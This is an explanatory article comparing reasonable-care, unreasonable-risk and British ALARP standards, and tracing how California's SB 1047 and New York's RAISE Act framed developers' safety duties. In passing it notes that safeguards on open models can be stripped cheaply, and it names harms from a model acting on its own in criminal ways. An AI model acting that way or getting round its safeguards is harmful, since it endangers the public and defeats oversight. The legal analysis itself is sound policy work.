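# Reasonable care and unreasonable risk standards in US state frontier AI bills

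## Reasonable care, unreasonable risk and "as low as reasonably practicable"

Legislators in California and New York have written three bills that set a legal standard of safety for companies building the most powerful AI models, often called frontier models. California's SB 1047 would have required those companies to take reasonable care to avoid mass-casualty or very costly harm. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act), as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned developers from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. California's SB 53 has instead required large developers, since January 2026, to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York has since rewritten the RAISE Act to resemble SB 53. The rewritten law takes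 effect on January 1, 2027, so the ban on unreasonable risk was never in force.

Reasonable care and unreasonable risk both come from the American law of negligence, and judges have spent about a century working out how to apply them. In Britain, people who run workplaces and hazardous industries have a related duty to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). None of the three American bills adopted this standard. All these standards involve comparing a risk with the cost of reducing it, but British law gives more weight to safety and puts the burden of proof on the defendant.

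### How American courts judge carelessness

Negligence is part of tort law, the mostly judge-made rules under which an injured person can sue for compensation. The plaintiff must prove four elements: the defendant owed a duty of care (duty) and failed to meet it (breach), the failure caused the injury (causation), and the plaintiff suffered a loss of a kind the law compensates (harm).

Duty is rarely the obstacle in a negligence claim for physical injury. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. They owe it to anyone their activity foreseeably puts at risk, with or without a contract. The duty therefore already applies to AI developers, even without legislation. Some legal scholars prefer strict liability, under which developers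 would pay for the harm they cause even if they took every proper precaution. Courts reserve that rule for a short list of activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Ramakrishnan's 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that negligence is the better main rule for AI because it is more general and more flexible.

Breach, an element of negligence, is a failure to take reasonable care, meaning the care a reasonable person would take in the same circumstances. A jury usually decides whether the defendant took that care. Jurors consider what the defendant could have foreseen, since nobody is careless for failing to guard against a danger that no sensible person would have anticipated. But courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think it would be unfair to make the defendant pay, as van der Merwe and colleagues observe.

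Jurors also hear what other firms in the same trade do. Courts generally treat a failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. Following them is some evidence of care, but not a complete defense. The leading authority for that is *The T.J. Hooper*, which the Second Circuit (the federal appeals court that covers New York) decided in 1932. Two tugs had lost barges loaded with coal in an Atlantic gale in March 1928. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, but the tugs had no working receivers because their owner had supplied none and the crews' own sets were broken. Judge Learned Hand accepted that there was no general custom of equipping tugs with radios, and that only one towing line did so.

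Hand still found the owner at fault. An adequate radio set cost little, worked reasonably well if maintained, and gave the barges a great deal of protection. Hand wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. Later judges have continued to use the rule. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* (1932), an index of decisions citing the case, lists a 1999 Ohio appeal over a train derailment and a 2000 federal case over temperature-sensitive cargo. Under the rule, a company in a young industry with a handful of leading firms cannot prove it took reasonable care just by showing that its competitors do no more.

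Hand put the same reasoning into algebra fifteen years later, in the Second Circuit's *United States et al. v. Carroll Towing Co., Inc., et al* (1947). On January 4, 1944, a tug's crew working in New York harbor accidentally set loose a barge carrying flour, which drifted off and sank. The bargee, the employee whose job was to watch the barge, had gone ashore. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had itself been careless in leaving it unattended. Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* sets out the test that Hand proposed. Call the probability of an accident P, the size of the injury L and the burden of taking adequate precautions B. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

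B < P × L.

Lawyers and economists now usually apply the formula to one precaution at a time. P × L is then the expected loss that the precaution would avert, so the benefit of a safeguard that halves a risk is half of the expected loss from that risk.

Hand put no figures into the formula. He concluded from the circumstances, especially how busy the wartime harbor was, that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours. Two years later, in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), he wrote that statistics on the probability of harm are never available and that the formula, if useful at all, only helps draw attention to whichever factor decides the case.

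### Unreasonable risk in the Restatements

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers, publishes summaries of the common law called Restatements. Courts often follow them, although they are not statutes. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) defines negligence as conduct that falls below the standard the law sets to protect others against unreasonable risk of harm. Under the Restatement, a risk is unreasonable when it outweighs what the law regards as the usefulness of the act, or of the particular way the person did it.

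The volume of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* on physical harm (2010) defines negligence as failing to exercise reasonable care under all the circumstances. The main factors are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of the precautions that would eliminate or reduce it, which correspond to Hand's P, L and B. "Reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" therefore describe much the same balance. Someone who omits a precaution whose benefit outweighs its burden has failed to take reasonable care, and the remaining risk is, to that extent, unreasonable.

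The two standards can still lead to different results when a developer has installed every safeguard whose benefits justify its burden, but its model remains very dangerous. The developer's counsel would say that it took reasonable care. A judge working from the older Restatement would also compare the remaining risk with the usefulness of releasing the model at all. In Hand's terms, withholding the model is also a precaution, and its burden B is everything that the company and the public would lose by going without the model. A judge could also ask whether release was justified when applying "reasonable care", but a ban on deployments that create an unreasonable risk raises that question directly.

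The comparison also includes benefits to people other than the developer, which can be large for a general-purpose technology. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because negligence accounts for such benefits. The AI bills did not define "unreasonable risk", and a court would probably have looked to this body of law for a definition.

### The British duty

The standard account of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a death in a coal mine. The textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable* notes that the claimant was a widow whose husband had died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The regulation at issue required the mine's owner to take precautions so far as was reasonably practicable. According to the summary in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith held that an owner must weigh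 the amount of risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability by showing "a gross disproportion between them", the risk being insignificant next to the sacrifice. *ALARP*, a presentation for occupational hygienists (Bampton, 2025), also quotes Asquith's statement that the owner must make this comparison before the accident.

Parliament based the modern system on the same phrase. Section 2 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees so far as is reasonably practicable, and section 3 extends the duty to other people whom the business puts at risk. Edwards was a civil claim, but breaching the general duties in the 1974 Act is a criminal offence and does not give an injured person a right to sue. Elliott and Appleby point out in *Legislation and proportionality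 reckoning with risk* that the maximum penalty was originally an unlimited fine.

Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, which is still in force, requires an accused employer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. This is unusual in criminal law, and some members of Parliament disliked it from the start. Hansard (1975) records one of them, Trevor Skeet, asking the government to move the burden of proof back to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying that defendants will already have considered what means are practicable as part of their duty under the statute. The argument is that employers can present that assessment in court unless they failed to make it, which would itself be a breach.

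The likelihood of an accident still counts, as it does in American law. In *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (House of Lords, 1990), Lord Jauncey said that a court must weigh the chance of the risk coming about against the means, including the cost, of eliminating it. Hopkins (2015), in *The Need for a General Duty of Care*, calls ALARP the common-law duty of care transferred into legislation. That seems right about ALARP's origins, but it understates the difference that gross disproportion makes, a difference the regulator itself stresses.

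The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator for most British workplaces, presumes that an employer should adopt a safeguard. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, written for inspectors, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate if it spared five workers bruised knees, but plainly not if it prevented an explosion that could kill 150 people. Between these extremes, an employer may have to adopt a measure even when its costs exceed its benefits in a standard cost-benefit analysis.

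Most cases never require such a comparison. Inspectors compare what the employer does with relevant good practice, meaning standards that HSE has recognized as satisfying the law. Where a technology is too new to have such standards, the employer follows existing practice as far as it applies and then considers what more it could do, again with a presumption in favor of doing it. HSE also warns its inspectors against assuming that a high standard binds a whole industry because a few firms have adopted it. Hand's decision about the tugs is consistent with that warning, since the owner lost because radios were cheap and useful, not because one towing line had installed them.

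Nobody has settled how gross a disproportion has to be. In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, HSE says that it has no algorithm for deciding this and that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors matter. There are only rules of thumb. In the 1980s, HSE told the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station that costs could run to three times the benefits for risks to workers. For members of the public, it proposed a factor of 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high. *HID's approach to 'as low as reasonably practicable' (ALARP) decisions*, an HSE note for inspectors of major industrial hazards, used a similar sliding scale. The factor began at 1 or 2 for risks close to broadly acceptable and reached at least 10 near the point where a risk became intolerable. HSE has since withdrawn that line of guidance, and in June 2025 it said that it was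 reviewing its general ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001.

Above a certain level, British regulators consider a risk "intolerable" and do not let an operator justify it by the cost of reducing it. For major industrial sites, the same note proposed treating a risk as intolerable if the yearly chance of an accident that kills fifty or more people is greater than one in 5,000.

The gross disproportion test also has critics in Britain. In the UK Supreme Court's *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011), a case about workers' hearing loss, Lord Mance called it "an unjustified gloss" on wording that requires an employer only to do what is reasonably practicable. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) quotes the remark to support a reform that Nail's law firm had recommended to a government taskforce on nuclear regulation. The taskforce, led by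 the economist John Fingleton, agreed in November 2025 that the test should be whether a measure is proportionate, given the overall level of risk.

The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), published in March, responded by acknowledging that no statute defines "grossly disproportionate" and promising nuclear employers a definition by the end of the year. The work appears to be running late. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported at the end of September that some of the promised clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days overdue. An AI law modelled on ALARP would therefore borrow a standard whose central term is under revision in the UK, where the standard originated.

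### A worked example

Suppose that a developer is deciding whether to add a safeguard that costs $30 million a year. Without it, the yearly chance that the developer's model causes a $10 billion loss is 0.5%. With it, the chance falls to 0.3%. The safeguard removes 0.2 percentage points of probability, and its expected benefit is

0.002 × $10 billion = $20 million a year.

The safeguard costs $30 million (B in the Hand formula) and averts a loss of $20 million, so leaving it out is not negligent under the formula. Simple balancing would require the developer to spend up to $20 million.

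Under a gross disproportion test with an illustrative factor of 3, the developer must adopt the safeguard unless its cost exceeds three times its benefit. The ceiling rises to $60 million, so the $30 million safeguard becomes compulsory. It would also be compulsory with a factor of 2, which sets the ceiling at $40 million, or a factor of 10, which sets it at $200 million. In this example, any factor above 1.5 reverses the result of the American test.

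British guidance gives a range from 1 to 10 rather than a single factor, and courts seldom do this kind of calculation. American judges usually instruct jurors to consider what a reasonable person would do, without giving them a formula. According to Hopkins, British courts have never endorsed cost-benefit analysis that relies on an assumed value of life, and Britain's offshore safety regulator has moved away from it toward relying on good industry practice.

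The 0.5% and 0.3% figures pose a deeper difficulty, because there are no agreed probabilities for AI catastrophes. Even for chemical plants and oil platforms, where engineers have decades of accident records, the HSE note on major hazards put the uncertainty in accident frequency at a factor of ten or more. An error of that size matters more than the choice of multiplier. If the safeguard actually cuts the yearly chance of disaster by 0.02 percentage points, its benefit is $2 million, and even a multiplier of 10 would not make a $30 million safeguard compulsory. If it cuts the chance by 2 percentage points, the benefit is $200 million, and the Hand formula requires the safeguard without a multiplier.

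When the evidence is this poor, the burden of proof may decide the case. If expert testimony leaves the court unable to tell whether a precaution's benefit is $2 million or $200 million, a plaintiff suing for negligence in California would lose, because the plaintiff has to prove that the developer omitted a precaution worth taking. A company prosecuted in England would be convicted on the same evidence, because it has to prove that the precaution was not reasonably practicable. HSE took a similar approach to regulation in its note, expecting operators to adopt measures that look reasonable on their face where uncertainty is large or the worst case would kill many people.

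The risk in the example would probably alarm a British inspector even before any multiplier was considered. If the $10 billion loss included fifty deaths, a yearly chance of 0.5% would be 25 times the limit that HSE proposed for major industrial sites, and the chance with the safeguard in place would still be 15 times the limit. HSE has never applied this limit to software, but the comparison shows how high the risk assumed in the example is.

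### Judging care before harm and after it

Under both negligence and ALARP, courts consider what the defendant could have known beforehand. Asquith said so expressly for ALARP, and American courts apply the same principle through foreseeability. The two systems differ on whether anyone can enforce the duty before something goes wrong.

Harm is one of the four elements of a negligence claim, so a person who has merely lived near a badly run chemical works has no claim for damages. Under the 1974 Act, by contrast, inspectors can act before anyone is injured if they decide that an employer has not reduced its risks far enough. Operators of the most hazardous sites must show the regulator that the necessary measures are in place. Hopkins considers the leverage that the general duty gives regulators one of its important consequences. If an operator proposes a procedure that falls short of good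 practice, the regulator can reject it without finding a specific rule against it.

Liability imposed only after harm occurs works worst when the harm is enormous. A company can pay damages only up to what it owns, so, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, liability gives it no financial reason to guard against the part of a loss that exceeds its resources. In the earlier example of a $10 billion loss, suppose the developer is worth $1 billion and a cheaper safeguard, at $10 million a year, brings the same reduction in risk. The safeguard easily passes the Hand test because it averts $20 million in expected losses. But the developer can lose at most $1 billion, so the safeguard saves it only $2 million a year in expected damages, and a manager looking only at liability would leave it out. Some judges also limit damages for very large disasters on the ground that unlimited liability would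 be unfair, which weakens the incentive further.

Ramakrishnan also objects that a developer that investigates the dangers of its own model creates documents that a plaintiff can later use to prove those dangers were foreseeable. Fear of lawsuits can therefore discourage the research and disclosure that everyone else depends on. Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability but concludes that liability after the fact is inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse, and that government or independent experts need power to check developers' work in advance.

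A legislature can provide for such checks without adopting ALARP by writing "reasonable care" or "unreasonable risk" into a statute and authorizing a public official to enforce the duty before an accident. It then has to decide what the official may demand to see, and whether the developer or the state must prove the case.

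## How California's SB 1047 moved from safety assurance to reasonable care

SB 1047 began with a stricter test than reasonable care. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions between then and September. Under the earliest versions, developers had to decide, before training a very large model, whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities. From late June, the bill required every developer of such a model to have a safety plan that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, its term for mass-casualty or very costly disasters. In August, legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care".

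### Ruling out hazardous capabilities before training

The first draft, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and models of similar ability. Its central concept was the "hazardous capability", an ability that would make certain disasters significantly easier to cause. These disasters included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the same amount of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to bring it out.

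Before training, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility that a covered model has a hazardous capability" or might come close to having one, allowing for a safety margin and later modifications. Because an untrained model could not be tested, the draft let developers rely on comparisons with other models. A planned model qualified if it would score lower on all relevant benchmarks than a model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than one that already had a determination. The developer then certified the basis for its conclusion, under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, an office that the bill would have created in the state's Department of Technology.

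A developer that could not make the determination could still train its model, but it had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and implement industry best practices and all applicable guidance from the division and the federal standards institute. It also had to write a safety and security protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would prevent critical harms. The developer could not train the model, or later release it, if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After training, it had to test the model and could try again to make the determination. If it still could not, a senior executive had to certify compliance to the division every year.

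The draft required the attorney general to sue if there was reasonable cause to believe that a developer was breaking these rules. The court could impose a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, and up to 30% for a later violation. It could impose these penalties even if no harm had occurred, but could issue injunctions, including orders to delete the model, only if there was harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

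Amendments in the spring made the determination less risky for developers but did not change its central wording. Under the March version, summarized in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a developer that wrongly cleared its model still complied if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties. This protection did not cover unreasonable determinations. Under the April 8 text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a determination was unreasonable if it was wrong because the developer had ignored a foreseeable risk. A risk was foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or a body such as the division, had already identified it.

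On April 16, the California Legislature renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and changed "shall" to "may", so developers no longer had to consider whether they qualified. The same amendments let the attorney general decide whether to sue. They also extended the penalty of perjury to the certifications developers filed after training and every year.

These drafts came close to reversing the burden of proof, but only before training. They treated any model above the computing threshold as potentially dangerous until its developer could rule that out and swear to its reasons. A British employer prosecuted under the 1974 Act must similarly prove that it could not reasonably have done more. But in California no official had to agree with the developer. The division could review certifications, publish summaries and advise the attorney general, but it could not refuse permission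 to train. Training a model that the developer could not clear did not in itself break the law.

The drafts did not relieve the attorney general of a plaintiff's usual burden of proving a violation in court. They did not say who had to prove whether a developer that relied on the exemption qualified for it. A judge might have put that burden on the developer, because parties often have to prove the exceptions they invoke.

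### Reasonable assurance

On June 5, the California Legislature replaced the bill's language about excluding possibilities with a requirement that a developer claiming the exemption "provide reasonable assurance" that its model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Under a new definition, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", which left courts to decide how much confidence was enough. Auditors use the same phrase for a high but not absolute level of confidence, and a judge might have adopted that meaning.

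The June 5 version also covered fewer companies, because a model now had to use more than $100 million of computing power as well as pass the 10^26 threshold. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* notes that some supporters of regulation thought this watered the bill down. Legislators also tied the civil penalty to the cost of that computing power and postponed it so that it covered only violations from 2026 onward. For a model that used $100 million of computing power, the penalty could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

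The exemption lasted only two more weeks. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that it put developers in a "perpetual catch-22", since they had to test a model to learn whether it qualified but could not train it until they knew. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quotes this argument with approval, but the argument misreads the bill, which expressly let developers train without the exemption if they accepted the other duties. The committee's better reason for abolishing the exemption was that the bill treated models above the threshold as inherently risky, so it made little sense to excuse some of them from every safeguard.

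The committee's amendments, which entered the bill on June 20, required every developer of a covered model to write a protocol before training. The protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing "an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm". Compliance now depended on how much risk the model posed, whatever its capabilities. For instance, a model containing extensive information about dangerous pathogens could meet the standard if its safeguards kept the risk of misuse reasonable.

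The amendments dropped the duty to refrain from training but strengthened the rule on release. The committee worried that a duty to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model might only require a developer to try its best, so it replaced the duty with a flat prohibition. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out that the prohibition covered commercial and public use but left unclear whether it covered in-house use. The final bill resolved most of that uncertainty by extending the ban to any use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance.

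Developers still had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, within 30 days of first releasing a model and then every year. From 2028 they would also have needed a certificate from an accredited outside auditor before release. The Frontier Model Division moved to the Government Operations Agency, under a new five-member board. It gained the power to revise the computing thresholds from 2027, but developers now only had to consider its guidance. Earlier drafts had required developers without an exemption to implement it.

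The committee's analysis also quotes a principle from TechEquity, an advocacy group, that the "burden of proof must lie with developers, vendors, and deployers". The committee did not write such a rule into the bill, and it removed the exemption, which was the provision that most resembled one.

### Whether developers had to "prove" safety

Opponents said the bill would make developers "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe, a claim that Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) checks against the bill's text. Researchers at Caltech called that degree of confidence "virtually impossible" in a letter opposing the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher at Stanford, said coders and entrepreneurs would have to "predict every possible use" of their models. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, told lawmakers that the bill would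 "rely on standards that do not exist" (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024).

Brookings agrees that nobody could provide such a guarantee but finds that the bill did not require one. When the Caltech letter appeared, the bill required reasonable assurance, which it expressly distinguished from full or practical certainty. The phrase "every possible use" was also wrong, because the bill covered only critical harms.

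The critics' description fits the drafts from February to May somewhat better, since excluding a possibility sounds much like proving a negative. But developers only had to exclude the possibility "reasonably", and could train the model without doing so.

The critics had a stronger argument about modified models. The Assembly committee itself wrote that a developer would be responsible for "guaranteeing the safety" of its model while other people retrained it with up to nearly a third of the original computing power, and that this might not be possible. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (small pieces of text), while OpenAI's guidance indicated that retraining on roughly 200,000 tokens could begin to change a model's behavior. The committee responded by letting the division adjust the retraining threshold later.

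This difficulty was greatest for open models, which anyone can download and alter. Brookings reports that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer planning to publish such a model would have struggled to give reasonable assurance about altered copies. Although the bill did not require proof, even reasonable assurance may have been impossible for the most capable open models.

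Li also feared that requiring developers to be able to shut down their models would end open release, because developers cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Brookings considers the June wording ambiguous on this point. The August amendments resolved the ambiguity by limiting the requirement to models the developer controls.

Y Combinator, which funds and advises startups, promoted the idea that the bill's perjury provision could send developers to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software. Wiener replied, "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," and said the same of incorrect predictions about a model's performance. Brookings supports Wiener on the law, since perjury in California requires willfully stating something one knows to be false. Prosecutors seldom bring perjury charges and convictions are rarer still, though some people warned that an ambitious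 prosecutor could misuse the provision.

### The August amendments

In July 2024, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote to Wiener asking for changes to the bill. The company argued that AI safety was too young a field for the state to set standards and fine developers for missing them before any harm had occurred. Brookings credits Anthropic with asking Wiener to narrow enforcement before harm, a request he largely granted. *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (Crouse, 2024) also linked the August amendments to the company.

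Wiener's allies presented the changes as a response to many groups. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors, mentions conversations with industry, academics and the open-source community. Calvin says the safety standard changed because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. "Reasonable care", the most common standard in tort law, would focus on testing and reducing risk. Brookings suspects that the false claims about proof also helped remove "reasonable assurance".

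The final text required a protocol that would satisfy the developer's "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer still had to write the protocol before training, but it no longer had to specify its tests that early. Instead, it would record the tests and results before release. Calvin explains that testing is iterative and that developers may not be able to plan it all in advance.

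The amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division. The Government Operations Agency took over its work on computing thresholds, safety guidance and rules for auditors, and the supervising board grew from five members to nine. Developers would publish their protocols, with redactions, and send their statements of compliance to the attorney general. Those statements would no longer be made under penalty of perjury, but California's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government would still apply.

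### Whether reasonable care was a lower standard

Brookings judges that reasonable assurance probably demanded more care and confidence than reasonable care, but that reasonable care has centuries of precedent. It concludes that the change probably made the bill less rigorous and more predictable. The wording of the two versions supports that view, because the standard shifted from how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion about the model to how the developer behaved.

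Suppose a developer runs every test a competent laboratory would run and still cannot tell whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon. Under the June text, the attorney general could argue that the protocol was inadequate because it did not provide assurance. Under the August text, the attorney general would have to show that a reasonable developer would have acted differently. The change therefore shifted most of the burden of scientific uncertainty from the developer to the state.

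The difference was probably modest, however. A court could find it careless to release a model despite so much uncertainty, and both versions separately banned release if the risk was unreasonable. The drafters had also expected from the start that juries would judge developers' conduct. The February draft required the Frontier Model Division to prepare model jury instructions, taking into account the quality of a developer's protocol, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated risks. The August version used much the same factors to decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

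The reasonable care standard also added little to the duty developers already owed under negligence law. The final bill mainly added paperwork, outside audits and a public official who could enforce the duty.

The August amendments weakened the attorney general's powers more clearly than they weakened the standard. Brookings calls the limit on lawsuits before harm the most significant amendment and says it greatly reduced the bill's protective power. But Brookings overstates the limit by saying the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. The final text restricted civil penalties in roughly that way but did not restrict injunctions, and thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* also notes that injunctions remained available. Calvin adds that California courts grant them only against conduct that threatens irreparable injury. A developer with a careless protocol could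 therefore face a court order before any harm occurred, but would no longer risk the $10 million penalty that the June text allowed for a $100 million model.

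## What SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would have required

The final version of SB 1047, which the California Legislature sent to Newsom, would have held developers to a standard of reasonable care in most of their work. One provision, section 22603(c), would instead have banned the use or release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it did not mention care.

### Models and harms covered

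The bill kept the June thresholds for a "covered model": more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power. Developers estimated that cost themselves from average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, or trained it further on additional data, counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. From 2027, the Government Operations Agency could change the operation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which rose only with inflation. The agency could therefore exempt some models by raising the operation thresholds, but it could not extend the bill to models that cost less than the dollar thresholds.

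The original developer also had duties concerning "covered model derivatives", which included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with less computing power than the threshold. The wording is awkward and, read literally, could exclude fine-tuning that costs less than $10 million. Both supporters and opponents assumed that it included this cheaper fine-tuning, which is the kind most people would do.

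The definition of critical harm kept the first draft's main categories and its thresholds of mass casualties or, for cyberattacks and a model's own criminal conduct, $500 million of damage. It also included other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill did not specify how many deaths counted as "mass casualties". The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), which urged legislators to vote no, complained that the definition was broad enough to include automated phishing campaigns. The definition did cover such a campaign if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

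The bill excluded harms that resulted from information "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". Calvin explains that this exclusion would not apply if a model pieced together obscure virology papers into a recipe for a weapon, because only a specialist could do that unaided. In the comments on *My takes on SB 1047*, an essay by a supporter of the bill, one commenter objected that a developer could still be liable when its model merely explained public information very clearly. Another replied that the test was whether ordinary people could find the information, not whether they already knew it, and that smaller AI models outside the bill already gave them access to most public information. The second reading fits the text better, and it means the exclusion would have broadened as those smaller models improved.

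A critical harm also had to be one that the model caused or "materially enabled". On the essay's rough reading, a model that halved a terrorist's costs probably would not have materially enabled the attack, since a determined terrorist would have gone ahead anyway, but a model that cut those costs a hundredfold probably would have.

### Duties before training

Section 22603 listed a developer's duties in the order that a company builds and releases a model. Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated and well-funded attackers. It also had to be able to promptly shut down the training run, the model and every copy under its control. When doing so, it had to consider whether a sudden shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure that relied on the model.

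The bill would then have required the developer to implement its safety and security protocol. The protocol's protections had to be enough, if they worked, to fulfil the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer also had to state the protocol's requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether it was following them. A promise to withhold any model that raised novices' success at specified laboratory tasks above a specified level would probably have met this standard, while a promise to "test thoroughly for biological risks" would probably have been too vague.

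The protocol had to identify a testing procedure that took reasonable care to find out whether the model, or a modified copy, posed an unreasonable risk. The developer had to explain how its tests accounted for what other people might later do with the model, such as removing its safeguards, connecting it to new tools, or using it to help build another powerful model. The protocol also had to describe when the developer would order a shutdown and how it could amend the protocol.

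Senior staff would have had to make sure that the developer implemented its safety and security protocol as written, and the developer would have had to review the protocol every year. A final catch-all clause would have required reasonable care to implement any other appropriate measures against unreasonable risks, so a developer could not have defended itself simply by showing that it had taken the listed measures.

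### Duties at release and afterwards

Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer would also have had to keep records of its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them and, under subdivision (b)(3), "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against critical harm.

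Subdivision (b)(4) required reasonable care to ensure that people could trace the model's actions, and any critical harm that resulted, back to the model. The bill prescribed no method and required accuracy only "to the extent reasonably possible". A company that hosted its own model could have kept logs of what users had it do, but a company that published its model for download would have had far less information for tracing.

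From January 1, 2026, SB 1047 would have required the developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents, assessed compliance and internal controls, identified any violations and recommended improvements. The developer would have had to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report and give the attorney general the full version on request. thezvi cited a lightly traded prediction market that gave an 81% chance that such an audit would be available for less than $500,000, which is 0.5% of the computing cost of a $100 million model.

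Anthropic (2024) was more concerned about what auditors would have to assess than about the cost of audits. In an August 21 letter to Newsom, the company pointed out that auditors had to check compliance with the entire section of the bill, including its language about reasonable care. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised to run, but a jury normally decides whether a reasonable company would have run different ones. The Government Operations Agency was to issue binding rules for auditors by January 2027, a year after the first audits were due to begin.

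SB 1047 would have required the developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign each statement of compliance. The statement would have had to assess what critical harms the model might reasonably cause and the risk that the protocol would not be enough to prevent them. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model, to the attorney general.

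The bill would not have required an official or auditor to approve a model before its release. The developer would have judged first whether its own care was reasonable. The attorney general could have challenged that judgment in court, but would have had the burden of proof.

### Whether a careful developer could break the release ban

Subdivision (b)(3) governed how the developer chose and installed safeguards. Subdivision (c) instead addressed the risk from the model itself, prohibiting its use or release "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Courts usually assume that a legislature acts deliberately when it includes a phrase, here "reasonable care," in one provision and omits it from the next.

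Suppose a developer tests its model as rigorously as anyone could and installs every safeguard known to work, but the tests show that a determined user can still get substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. The developer has complied with (b)(3) because it took reasonable care over safeguards. If the remaining risk outweighs the benefits of release, releasing the model would still violate (c). The developer could comply with both provisions only by withholding the model until better safeguards existed.

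The case is harder if careful testing finds no danger and someone later discovers an easy way to make the model give weapons advice. A court would probably have rejected a literal reading of (c), under which the unreasonable risk existed from the start and the developer broke (c) on the day of release without any fault. Legislators took "unreasonable risk" from negligence law, which measures a risk by what a reasonable person could have recognized at the time. A ban on risks that nobody could have recognized would come close to strict liability, and a legislature that wanted strict liability would normally say so. But the ban also applied to continued use, so the developer would have had to fix or withdraw the model once it learned of the discovery.

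Other parts of the bill suggest that its drafters expected some risk to remain after a developer had done everything required. The bill required the signed statement to estimate the danger that would remain after full compliance with the protocol. It also protected employees who reported that a model posed an unreasonable risk "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". This protection shows that the drafters distinguished unreasonable risk from unlawful conduct, but it does not settle the meaning of (c), because it also covered models too small for the bill and models still in training.

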